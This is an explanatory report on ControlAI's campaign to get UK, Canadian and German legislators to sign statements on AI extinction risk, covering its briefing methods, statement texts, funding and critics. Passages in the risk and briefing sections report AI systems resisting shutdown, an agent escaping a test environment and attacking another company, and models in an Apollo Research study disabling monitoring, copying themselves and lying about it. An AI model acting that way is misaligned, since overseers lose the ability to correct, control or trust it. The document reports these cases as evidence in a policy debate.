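# Campaigns to win legislators' endorsement on AI extinction risk: how lawmakers are recruited and what their statements signify

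## What is an endorsement campaign on AI extinction risk, and how did these campaigns begin?

An endorsement campaign is an organised effort to get legislators to publicly sign a statement that someone else has written. The campaigns on AI concern extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. ControlAI, a London non-profit, runs the largest of them and has been recruiting lawmakers through a series of meetings since late 2024. On its website's front page, *Superintelligent AI*, the group reports that it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries and has over 125 supporters in the UK and over 30 in Canada.

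A typical recruitment starts with an email from ControlAI to an MP who has three to five staff, most of them busy with local problems. When the MP does not answer, ControlAI writes again, perhaps several times, until two of its advisers get a 45-minute meeting. The advisers first show the MP a one-sentence statement from 2023, whose signatories include two of the most eminent scientists in the field and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. MPs sometimes remark that even Bill Gates signed it. The advisers begin this way because an MP who was first told that AI could kill everyone would ask how, and would have no reason to trust the answer. They then explain the risk and ask the MP to support a four-sentence statement. If the MP agrees, ControlAI puts their name and photograph on a public page. The advisers also ask which colleague they should see next.

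García Martínez, a ControlAI adviser who briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, describes this routine in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. By the campaign's own count, one in three signed, but that figure covers only people who had agreed to a meeting.

Signatories of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for the UK recall the experts' warning of 2023 and distinguish useful specialised AI from superintelligent AI, which "would compromise national and global security". They call on the UK to keep a promise of binding regulation, meaning legal duties on developers that a public authority can enforce. Signing the statement is a narrower act than voicing concern about AI, which US legislators have done without endorsing a campaign's text. Senators listed doomsday scenarios among the possible risks of AI in a policy roadmap published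 by the Office of Sen. Schumer, and members of a House subcommittee voiced fears of destruction at a roundtable in April 2026, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Min.

### What the risk is

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades without threatening anyone, because their ability is limited to chess.

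Campaigners define superintelligence in different ways. ControlAI's front page describes it as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation, while the Canadian version of its *Campaign Statement* uses the term for systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The Canadian wording makes danger part of the definition, so a system that outdid people at everything but stayed under control would not count as superintelligent. Anyone who accepts this definition must accept that superintelligence is a threat, whereas under the ordinary definition that claim has to be argued for separately.

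The argument starts from how companies make these systems. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they train an AI model by having an algorithm adjust a very large neural network until its outputs fit the data. They can learn little about how the finished network works by inspecting it. García Martínez quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessing that researchers understood maybe 3% of how it works. Developers therefore cannot simply look up a model's aims. If its aims differ from theirs, correction or shutdown would get in the way, and a sufficiently capable model can work that out and act to prevent it, even without malice or consciousness. People notice and step in when a weak system does this, but they might fail to stop one that is better than they are at planning, hacking and persuasion. A system pursuing its own ends with the world's resources might leave no room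 for humans.

Only the early steps have anything like direct evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent it was testing had got out of a secure area and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that the agent was reportedly loose for a week before OpenAI realised. That is a failure of oversight, but it is still a long way from extinction, and people argue about the steps between the two.

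### Who believes it, and who doesn't

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, as well as Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement gives no probability, date or policy, which presumably helped so many people to agree on it.

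Few sitting legislators signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, is near the top of the list of signatories. A longer copy of the list includes two members of the House of Lords, Lord Fairfax and Lord Strathcarron, and an archived copy from 31 May 2023 includes a third, the former defence secretary Lord Browne of Ladyton. All three peers are now also on ControlAI's UK list, so at least a few of its supporters had taken a public position on extinction risk before the campaign reached them.

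Meta's leaders did not sign. Yann LeCun, who was then at Meta and had shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign either, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted at the time. LeCun has argued for years that intelligence brings no drive to dominate. If he is right, the argument for extinction risk fails at the step where a capable system starts resisting its makers.

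The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) collected the responses. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (making AI systems pursue intended goals), put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that concern generally rises with seniority. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a doom loop. Hubinger and Christiano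 had both signed the 2023 sentence, and their new statements added a probability and a nearer date.

Parliamentarians sometimes suspect that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investment. García Martínez responds that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees gave up millions of dollars in equity to do the same. Coxon also left two months before his shares would have vested. These departures are some evidence that the warnings are sincere, but they don't show that the warnings are correct.

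A commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, compares AI risk to the first atomic test in 1945. Some of the physicists feared beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. The commentary argues that AI scientists offer no such reassurance, so political leaders have a duty to listen. The comparison is also awkward for campaigners, because nobody has a similar calculation for superintelligence. Hubinger's 10 percent is a judgement, as is the Pentagon official's dismissal.

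### From experts to legislators

Soon after the 2023 statement, one advocate held between 50 and 70 meetings about AI risk with staff in the US Congress. The advocate mentioned loss of control only briefly, as one of a longer list of dangers. Staff were curious, and many wanted to see a draft bill. The advocate believed the main effect was that staff thought about AI more and gave it higher priority, though outsiders cannot verify this.

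The British government took up the subject itself, hosting an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The participating countries signed a non-binding declaration on cooperation. Ministers said legislation would eventually be necessary, "once understanding of risk has matured". When the House of Lords debated an AI bill in March 2024, one peer called Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's position incoherent because he spoke of an existential threat but saw no need for a new regulator. The exchange is in Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

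Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election went further, promising binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. After Labour won, ControlAI could ask its MPs to sign something that held the party to its own programme, which was much easier than asking them to rebel. The government was slow to turn the promise into law. After the list had passed 100 names, a spokesperson for the technology department still replied that "AI is already regulated in the UK", according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*.

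ControlAI began briefing lawmakers in autumn 2024. García Martínez (2026), in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, dates the first briefing to September, while ControlAI's page on its UK work gives November. Early in the campaign, ControlAI's *Our Campaign* listed 24 UK "MPs and Officials".

The case for approaching legislators, when experts had already spoken out, rests partly on an argument that García Martínez's second account borrows from another advocate. That advocate estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every person doing advocacy, and thought the ratio should be reversed. On this view, the main problem is AI developers' private incentives. If each company believes it will lose by slowing down alone, another paper on extinction will not change its position, but a law that also binds its competitors might. Lawmakers also rarely read the papers.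 García Martínez found that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians in the first round of meetings were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of a chatbot. Technology companies, meanwhile, were already lobbying. In the US, the industry and its investors were mobilising up to $200 million for the 2026 elections through two super PACs, groups that may spend without limit on campaigns.

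Researchers can reply that for years advocates had very few worked-out laws to ask for. The congressional staff who wanted to see a bill in a way supported this point. García Martínez accepts that research has to come first and disputes only how long that stage should last.

### Why a signature and not a private nod

Campaigners say they want "common knowledge". Strictly speaking, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose that 60 MPs each privately think AI might cause human extinction, but assume their colleagues would find the idea absurd. All 60 keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence as confirmation. A private briefing could convince a 61st MP without the others finding out, whereas everyone who reads a public list learns what the others think and that the others can read the same list.

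The Center for AI Safety had applied the same reasoning to experts. When it published its one-sentence statement in 2023, it said that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many people shared those concerns. ControlAI uses "common knowledge" more loosely, to mean awareness that spreads through a parliament's own networks until campaigners no longer have to start from scratch with each member.

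The early reactions to ControlAI's text fit the theory fairly well. MPs and their staff repeatedly told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". They were predicting other people's willingness to sign, and they were wrong, since more than 100 had signed by February 2026.

Another reason is that parliamentarians seldom tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time, so warm words afterwards carry little information. García Martínez treats a signature, an introduction to a colleague or an offer to sponsor an event as the evidence that a briefing worked. A signature also gives the lawmaker something to explain to journalists and constituents, which leads to more discussion of the subject.

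However, the list includes only the third who said yes and omits the two thirds who did not, so a reader who treats it as a measure of opinion in Parliament will overestimate the support. It also adds little evidence about AI itself, since many of the signatories learned of the danger from a briefing that relied on the experts of 2023.

### Who can sign, and what else they can do

In the UK Parliament, voters elect the 650 MPs of the House of Commons, while the peers of the House of Lords are unelected and mostly appointed for life. Peers can revise and delay most bills but can seldom block them permanently. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also have devolved legislatures, which make law on matters such as health and schools. Just under a third of García Martínez's first 70 or so briefings went to members of these devolved legislatures. Westminster keeps control of national security,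 the basis of the UK statement, so devolved members who sign bring publicity but can't vote on the central question.

Campaigns can rarely recruit serving ministers. Under collective responsibility, ministers must defend government policy in public or resign, so they cannot sign a demand that the government has not accepted. Their absence from a list of supporters is therefore no evidence of their private views. Campaigns recruit heavily among backbenchers, who hold no government or opposition front-bench post, and among former ministers. Viscount Camrose, who supports the UK statement, was minister for AI in the Sunak government.

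A backbencher who wants to do more than sign can introduce a private member's bill, which is any bill from a legislator outside the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. It reports on one that ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Sobel's bill seeks prohibition, a legal ban on developing superintelligence, which is a stronger demand than binding regulation. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. An MP can introduce a private member's bill in the Commons under the ten minute rule, which MPs often use mainly to get attention. The MP speaks for up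 to ten minutes in favour of the bill, and an opponent may reply for up to ten minutes.

An amendment, a proposed change to a bill already before Parliament, is more likely to succeed if the government needs that bill to pass. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes an amendment on catastrophic AI risk signed by 11 MPs from three parties, including the ControlAI signatories John McDonnell and Sir Desmond Swayne. Members can also pursue a subject through a select committee, a cross-party group that takes evidence and publishes recommendations. The government normally replies to the recommendations but can reject them.

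In the US Congress, a cosponsor is a legislator who formally adds their name to a colleague's bill. Cosponsors back a specific legal text, including its definitions and penalties, so they commit to more than someone who signs four general sentences.

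## Who runs the campaigns, and what do they ask lawmakers to sign?

ControlAI, a small organisation, wrote most of the texts on extinction risk that legislators have signed. Andrea Miotti founded it in October 2023 after working on policy at Conjecture, a London AI company. Conjecture co-founder Connor Leahy now directs ControlAI's work in the US, and his fellow co-founder Gabriel Alfour co-wrote its main appeal to donors. ControlAI's *About Us* names Miotti and eight colleagues. The pseudonymous lgonza, who co-wrote an assessment of the UK campaign, counts between nine and fifteen full-time staff during 2025 and early 2026, about three of whom focused on UK parliamentarians. Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), adds that Canada and Germany had one staff member each.

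Extinction was one of the group's early subjects, but it also campaigned against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. That was one of three campaigns it ran in quick succession before mid-2024. Since the end of 2024 it has campaigned only on extinction risk. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour explain the change and the plan behind it ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence).

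### The Direct Institutional Plan

The plan's goal is an international ban on superintelligence, which only governments can negotiate and enforce. Miotti and colleagues think ministers and officials seldom take bold positions unprompted. Ministers and officials respond to what they hear from colleagues, legislators, the press and voters. They can ignore a demand from one small faction, so the campaign tries to have many groups, including legislators, raise the concern with them at once.

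ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, which dates from the first months of the UK campaign, has two steps. Campaigners design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. Then they inform everyone with a part in the democratic process, from lawmakers to civil servants and journalists, and ask them to take a public position. ControlAI invites any citizen or organisation to do the same independently, and calls this approach the most direct way to tackle the problem because it goes through the institutions that already run society. The group also wants campaigners to speak plainly about extinction. Miotti and colleagues blame the lack of progress towards an international agreement on experts' failure to do so consistently. Most of the lawmakers ControlAI met had never heard anyone explain the risk.

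ControlAI also counts signatures to track its progress. Miotti and colleagues compare their method to a sales funnel and write that they can give a new graduate one of these numbers and tell them to "make it go up". Once signatures were accumulating, they also began counting public declarations in which a lawmaker they had briefed explicitly mentions extinction risk or preventing superintelligence. A speech about job losses or autonomous weapons does not qualify. They had counted 21 such declarations in the UK when they wrote. The second measure is harder to satisfy than the first, but both record what lawmakers say in public, and the plan depends on what governments then do.

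Miotti and colleagues put the chance of winning a ban at about 10% with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million, figures they say come mostly from gut feeling. The conditions they considered include the issue becoming one of the ten most prominent in the US and two or three other major countries, and China either joining or facing a coalition strong enough to deter it.

They think such a sum could be enough, even though American campaigns over abortion or marijuana cost hundreds of millions. Their reasoning is that almost nobody wants to die, so there is no natural opposing side. This seems too hasty, because most people who oppose a ban doubt that the risk is real, or that a rival country would stop, rather than accepting a known risk of extinction in exchange for profit. Someone who fears that China will build superintelligence first can be convinced of the danger and still want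 their own country to go faster. Similarly, alarmed politicians paid to build atomic weapons before other alarmed politicians limited them by treaty.

### Who pays

Miotti and colleagues invite gifts of $100,000 or more to ControlAI and say the group isn't set up to receive less, so it must rely on a few wealthy donors. In Britain it is a company limited by guarantee and not a registered charity, so charity law's limits on political campaigning don't apply to it. In the US it is a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that may lobby freely and need not publish its donors' names.

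Organisations that lobby the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, must enter their finances in a public register, and ControlAI's Washington office registered in January 2026. The Bundestag (2026) register shows donations totalling between €110,001 and €120,000 for February to December 2025, essentially all from an unrestricted gift by Secure Future Research. That would not have paid a team of nine to fifteen for a year, so most of ControlAI's money presumably came through its British company, which the entry does not appear to cover. The entry lists no lobbying spending for 2025.

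Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is one of the field's best-known donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants from Tallinn, including $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that also wants a ban, and $772,000 for the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. ControlAI, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute are not on the list. The fund publishes most but not all of its recommendations, so their absence is weak evidence that they were not recommended for grants.

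### PauseAI, the Future of Life Institute and Torchbearer

PauseAI is a protest movement that Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started in 2023. Volunteers do much of the work in its national branches, which choose their own targets. In Britain, members demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 and then took their complaint to parliamentarians.

PauseAI Germany has also registered as a lobbyist, and its entry differs from ControlAI's in the same register. The group's *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026) demands that international law ban the development of superintelligence. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve training runs, and independent testers would examine systems before release. In its own entry, ControlAI says that it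 promotes safety standards and oversight mechanisms for advanced AI. It mentions neither extinction nor a ban there, even though it tells donors that it speaks of nothing else.

The Future of Life Institute is older and far richer than either. Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded it in the US in 2014. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it digital coins with a market value of about $665 million at the time. A fraction of that would exceed the annual budget ControlAI is asking for. The institute is known for open letters, including a March 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Its leaders also work alongside ControlAI. Andrea lists Tegmark and his colleague Anthony Aguirre among the witnesses at Canadian parliamentary hearings that followed ControlAI's briefings there.

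Torchbearer Community supplies volunteers, training people with no advocacy experience to follow the Direct Institutional Plan. It is hardly independent of ControlAI, whose staff helped found it and are members. This affects how much weight the evidence can bear, because two Torchbearer members, lgonza and a co-author, wrote the most detailed assessment of ControlAI's effectiveness. They disclose the connection and say that ControlAI was able to comment on a draft.

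### What the texts commit a signer to

In each sentence of a campaign statement, the signer may assert something, report that other people have asserted it, or demand that somebody act. The table sorts the main texts this way.

| Text | The signer asserts | The signer reports | The signer demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, UK | Specialised AI boosts growth, innovation and public services; superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security | Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads call reducing extinction risk a global priority | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, as promised |
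| ControlAI, Canada | Superintelligent AI is not benign; several competing efforts to build it are under way | The same groups have warned of an extinction risk on a par with nuclear war | National security priority; an international regime, with verification, to prohibit superintelligence |
| ControlAI, Germany (April 2026) | As in Canada | As in Canada | As in Canada, with "Germans" for "Canadians" in one place |
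| PauseAI UK letter, August 2025 | Google released a model without the safety information it had promised | The company's own commitments of 2024 | A definition of deployment, a timetable for safety reports, the names of outside testers |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Nothing beyond what the demand implies | Nothing in the signed sentence | Prohibition until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |

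ControlAI's UK statement uses the word "extinction" only in a sentence that accurately reports what other people have said. A peer who thought the experts were exaggerating could sign without contradiction, provided they accepted that superintelligence would threaten security. Yet the Direct Institutional Plan describes the first twenty or so signatories as "recognizing extinction risks from AI". Some supporters summarise the text more narrowly. The sponsor of a bill on superintelligence, writing for PoliticsHome, described joining a coalition that recognises superintelligence as a security threat and backs binding regulation, which is accurate but doesn't mention extinction.

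The demand in the UK text is less specific than it appears. "The most powerful AI systems" could mean models already on sale, and "binding regulation" could mean anything from compulsory safety reports to a ban.

Canadian signers commit themselves to more. ControlAI's Canadian statement still attributes the extinction warning to experts, but it continues, "Despite this warning, multiple competing efforts to build superintelligent AI are underway," which implies that the warning is right. It also makes the warning stronger. In 2023, the experts signed a sentence saying that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Canadian statement, they warned that AI "poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war." Some of the 2023 signatories do think the dangers are comparable, but the sentence they signed only compared how much attention the dangers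 deserve.

The demand is that Canada negotiate a "trust but verify" regime, under which countries would prohibit superintelligence and check one another's compliance. Ronald Reagan made the phrase famous in arms talks with the Soviet Union.

The German statement is a lightly edited copy. In April 2026, ControlAI's German page called for protecting "Germans" from superintelligence but said that "Canada should negotiate" the international regime. Further down, it invited members of the House of Lords to get in touch. Read literally, the statement had its one listed supporter, the Bundestag member Matthias Mieves, calling on Canada to act and asking nothing of the German government. This was plainly a drafting error, and Mieves may well have agreed to a corrected wording.

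PauseAI UK's open letter, signed by sixty UK parliamentarians, differs in that it accuses one company, Google, of breaking a promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies promised to be open about how they test their most capable models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but published a detailed account of the safety tests only weeks later. It responded to the letter by saying that it was meeting its commitments. The dispute was partly about whether an "experimental" release counts as deployment, which is why the letter asks for a definition of deployment. Signers needed no opinion about superintelligence, only the view that companies should keep their promises and that Google had not. Two of them, Baroness Kidron and Lord Browne, also support ControlAI's statement, but adding the two lists together would not measure concern about extinction.

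The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is one sentence that calls for a prohibition and sets two conditions for lifting it. Its preamble mentions possible harms ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction, which let people sign for quite different reasons. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. Most of the best-known political figures who signed had left office, such as Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama. More than 130,000 people have signed, so any legislator among them is easy to overlook, whereas ControlAI lists each legislator on a page made for legislators.

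PauseAI Germany's registered demand sets almost the same two conditions. Under either text, a government could lift the ban without reversing its policy once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public wanted it. ControlAI's Canadian text contains no such conditions.

### From regulation to prohibition

ControlAI wanted a ban before it asked many lawmakers to support one. The Direct Institutional Plan, written when the UK list had just over twenty names, already proposed banning the deliberate development of superintelligence. It also proposed prohibiting precursors such as automated AI research and hacking, licensing advanced AI development, and requiring companies to show before they run a system that it will not use forbidden capabilities. The statement those signatories had backed asked only for binding regulation, and ControlAI changed its request to lawmakers afterwards.

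When the UK list passed 100 signatories in December 2025, Miotti praised them in remarks to the newspaper The Epoch Times, which California Insider also carried, and said that countries should prohibit superintelligence and seek an agreement to halt it everywhere. The statement they had signed contained neither demand. Miotti's remarks already included the definition of superintelligence that now opens the Canadian statement. A supporter of the campaign used the same words in an amendment to a UK cybersecurity bill in March 2026, according to Andrea.

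In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez presents the change as a sequence. The first statement was meant to raise awareness and build a coalition. As parliamentarians came to understand the subject, advisers could turn to policy, specifically a prohibition "in the foreseeable future", on the grounds that nobody can develop superintelligence safely or controllably. After one MP interrupted a briefing to ask what they could do about the problem, García Martínez began to bring up concrete next steps earlier.

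Miotti and colleagues give another reason to ask for a ban. They argue that experts disagree about every proposed method of building superintelligence safely, and that the only thing most of them can agree on is that it won't kill anyone if nobody builds it. A campaign that relies on expert authority therefore has the strongest support when it calls for a ban. Miotti and colleagues also fear that a government that is only vaguely worried will pass a weak law and consider the matter settled.

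The order of events also helps the campaign persuade lawmakers. A Labour MP could sign the UK statement as a loyal reminder of the party's manifesto, and by the time the campaign asked for a ban, it had a hundred names to show the next lawmaker. Critics might call this bait and switch, and the criticism has some force where campaigners cite the UK list in support of a prohibition. It seems unfair to the Canadian campaign, which puts the ban in the text, and to the later UK requests, in which ControlAI asked separately for support for a bill. Baroness Berger, one of the most active supporters, told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition of the threat, guardrails, and serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, all of which a person can want while opposing a ban.

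The statements also give signatories little information about the downsides of a ban. Miotti told The Epoch Times that a ban would leave many benign specialised applications untouched, and both the UK and Canadian texts include similar reassurances. Miotti and colleagues are franker in their appeal to donors, where they write that a ban would at a minimum significantly slow improvements in general-purpose AI, the kind most people now use, and that countries would forgo economic and military advantages. A legislator who signs the Canadian statement is in effect accepting these losses, and the signature would mean more if the statement acknowledged them.

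### The argument over "extinction"

Some staffers and MPs warned that the word "extinction" would put everyone off signing. García Martínez at times believed them, but the campaign kept the word. She explains that she would change a minor point after a little criticism, but would need much more evidence to change a central message, and that early feedback comes from a handful of people.

The hundred or so lawmakers who then signed refute the strong form of the warning. The word "extinction" may still reduce support, but ControlAI has not tested the statement against a version without it. The statement was also easier to sign because it reports that scientists fear extinction and doesn't ask lawmakers to say they believe it themselves. No campaign has asked them to sign "I believe AI could kill everyone", so it is unknown whether as many would.

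Other critics object to the focus on extinction itself. In June 2023, soon after the experts' one-sentence statement, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that talk of extinction helps technology companies and hinders regulation of existing harms, such as biased decisions and disinformation. Researchers including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender had made a similar case against the Future of Life Institute's pause letter that spring. The argument depends on attention being limited, so that worry about extinction displaces worry about discrimination or surveillance.

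Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested that assumption in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the US and the UK. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how concerned they were about various dangers. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about immediate harms. In every condition, participants worried considerably more about the immediate harms.

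This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, but it applies less directly to parliaments. The participants were members of the public who had read a few headlines, and a person can worry about one thing without worrying less about another. A legislature, however, has a fixed number of sitting days, and a minister may get one AI bill in a session. If that bill deals with superintelligence, other provisions may have to wait even though everyone still cares about them as much. No experiment has measured that kind of displacement. The finding that people care more about immediate harms is also awkward for campaigners, since it suggests that voters will reward action on those first.

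ControlAI partly concedes its critics' point. Miotti and colleagues say that they do not raise awareness of other AI risks, and that they would count staff time spent promoting "job loss" or "AI ethics" as a failure. They point to environmentalism, which in their view took on so many causes that it ended up opposing nuclear power, a technology that would have helped against climate change. García Martínez's experience suggests that the subjects compete less than this policy implies. She reports that sexualised deepfakes led some parliamentarians to doubt whether existing law was adequate and to look into AI more deeply.

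The remaining complaint is that nobody has settled what "superintelligence" means, which matters much more for a ban than for a statement of concern. The Direct Institutional Plan uses the word for systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. The Future of Life Institute uses it for systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This is a lower bar, since a system could outperform every individual and still fall short of humanity combined. ControlAI's Canadian definition is based on a system's consequences. The agent that got out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 met one part of that definition by escaping human oversight for a week, though nobody thinks it was superintelligent.

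Miotti and colleagues answer that their legal proposals are first drafts for negotiators to revise. García Martínez advises campaigners to defend the essential parts of a policy and compromise on the rest, but the definition is an essential part of a ban. The Direct Institutional Plan offers a more practical answer, which is to restrict precursors that an inspector could look for without first deciding what superintelligence is. Miotti says that Anthropic and OpenAI are already concentrating on AI that can improve and develop other AI, so a ban on one such precursor, automated AI research, would apply to work the companies are doing now.

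## How does a group without contacts persuade lawmakers to sign?

ControlAI knew nobody in Parliament when it began. lgonza and a co-author, who assessed its UK campaign, describe the group's method as a funnel because some people drop out at each of its five stages: a cold email, a briefing, a signature, a public statement in the member's own words, and action in Parliament.

García Martínez writes that briefings began in September 2024 and became systematic in November, so those two start dates are compatible. According to lgonza and the co-author, the cold emails started in December. That is the first month covered by the yearly results Andrea published, so they probably mistook the start of the reporting period for the start of the work. September is the better start date. Counting from then to early May 2026 gives 125 signatures in twenty months, or 75 a year, rather than their 125 in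 sixteen months, or about 94 a year.

### Getting a meeting

García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians who were already interested in AI. This led to some meetings, but it was slow and there were few such people. Writing to everybody worked better than she expected. In her first account, she attributes this to most members having few staff. A peer may have none, and a member of a devolved legislature has between two and four. Almost nobody in those offices has time to study AI, so a free 45-minute lesson in which they can ask "silly questions" is useful to them. Several told her that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI and that hearing about the risks was refreshing.

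She kept writing to people who hadn't answered. None of them got angry, and some thanked her. She thinks whether an MP replies depends largely on which email is at the top of the inbox when they have a free moment, so two unanswered messages are not a refusal. Before each meeting she searched Hansard for anything the member had said about AI.

By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 14 of them to staff alone, and held some follow-up meetings. MPs accounted for 42% of the briefings, peers for 35% and devolved members for 22%. MPs had made up only a little over a third of the first 70 or so, so they must have made up roughly half of the later ones. She tried out new arguments on staffers because they ask more questions than their employers and are franker about what they don't follow.

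Ministers were much harder to reach than backbenchers. In the government's published records for late 2024 to late 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry about AI policy, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings, while all the groups from outside the industry had 28 combined. A newcomer could hardly compete with that, but could get 45 minutes with a backbencher. MPs don't have to publish their meetings with lobbyists, so nobody knows how much attention the industry paid to backbenchers in that period.

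### What the advisers say

Once a member has seen the experts' one-sentence statement from 2023, the advisers have to explain why the experts are worried. García Martínez thinks most explanations fail because they start too far along. She avoids words such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) and doesn't mention AI systems that scheme until she has described how companies make them. Many parliamentarians assume that software does what someone wrote it to do, so the advisers tell them that AI is "grown, not built". Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when a system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to.

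They also bring evidence, such as a December 2024 study by Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models for deception. The researchers gave leading models a goal and let them discover that their developers planned to replace them or had a different goal. Some models tried to switch off the monitoring or copy themselves elsewhere, and some lied about it afterwards. García Martínez often showed members the report in The Times, headlined "'Scheming' ChatGPT tried to stop itself from being shut down". The headline is more alarming than the study, because in many of the tests the researchers had told the model to pursue its goal at all costs, and the replacement was fictional. The study is good evidence that models can behave this way, but weak evidence of how often they do so in ordinary use.

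Campaigners could also quote Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, who told the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". Labour MPs worried about sounding eccentric could point to a minister from their own party who had gone almost as far.

The advisers also compare AI with other dangerous industries. Engineers must show that a bridge will bear several times its expected load, drug companies must complete trials before they sell a medicine, and regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. Anyone who thinks AI should be exempt must argue either that those rules are excessive or that AI is different. García Martínez finds that people usually grasp this quickly, though they can get sidetracked into discussing bridges. The comparison supports the UK statement, which asks for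 regulation, better than it supports a ban. Regulators routinely approve bridges and medicines because they know what to test for, whereas ControlAI opposes superintelligence on the grounds that nobody knows how to make it safe.

For members who worry about what voters think, the advisers can cite a YouGov poll commissioned by ControlAI. It found that 79% of the British public wanted a UK regulator for AI and 87% wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. Large majorities therefore favored regulation, but the poll doesn't show that voters fear extinction or would choose a candidate because of it. The advisers also bring newspaper articles, which members often ask to keep.

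García Martínez tries to keep her pitch simple enough for parliamentarians to repeat. Those who sign will have to explain their decision to constituents and colleagues, and "It was a compelling pitch from nice people" isn't a sufficient explanation. She keeps about 80% of the pitch the same between meetings and experiments with the rest, watching for when the member writes something down. She once took notes so frantically herself that she made a parliamentarian uneasy.

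García Martínez also learned not to hurry. On a busy day in Portcullis House, where MPs have offices, an MP offered to fetch coffee for her and a colleague. She looked at the queue and declined, but the colleague accepted, and she spent the next five minutes wishing they hadn't. The colleague told her afterwards that if they rushed in and could spare time only for their talking points, the MP would feel that they just wanted to make a sale and leave, so she now accepts the coffee.

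### Which objections come up

The most common difficulty is that AI does not look dangerous to people who have barely used it. One staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". She jokes that a robot doing a backflip is more convincing than any pitch. This objection has weakened since 2025, without help from campaigners, because the systems have improved and more people use them at work.

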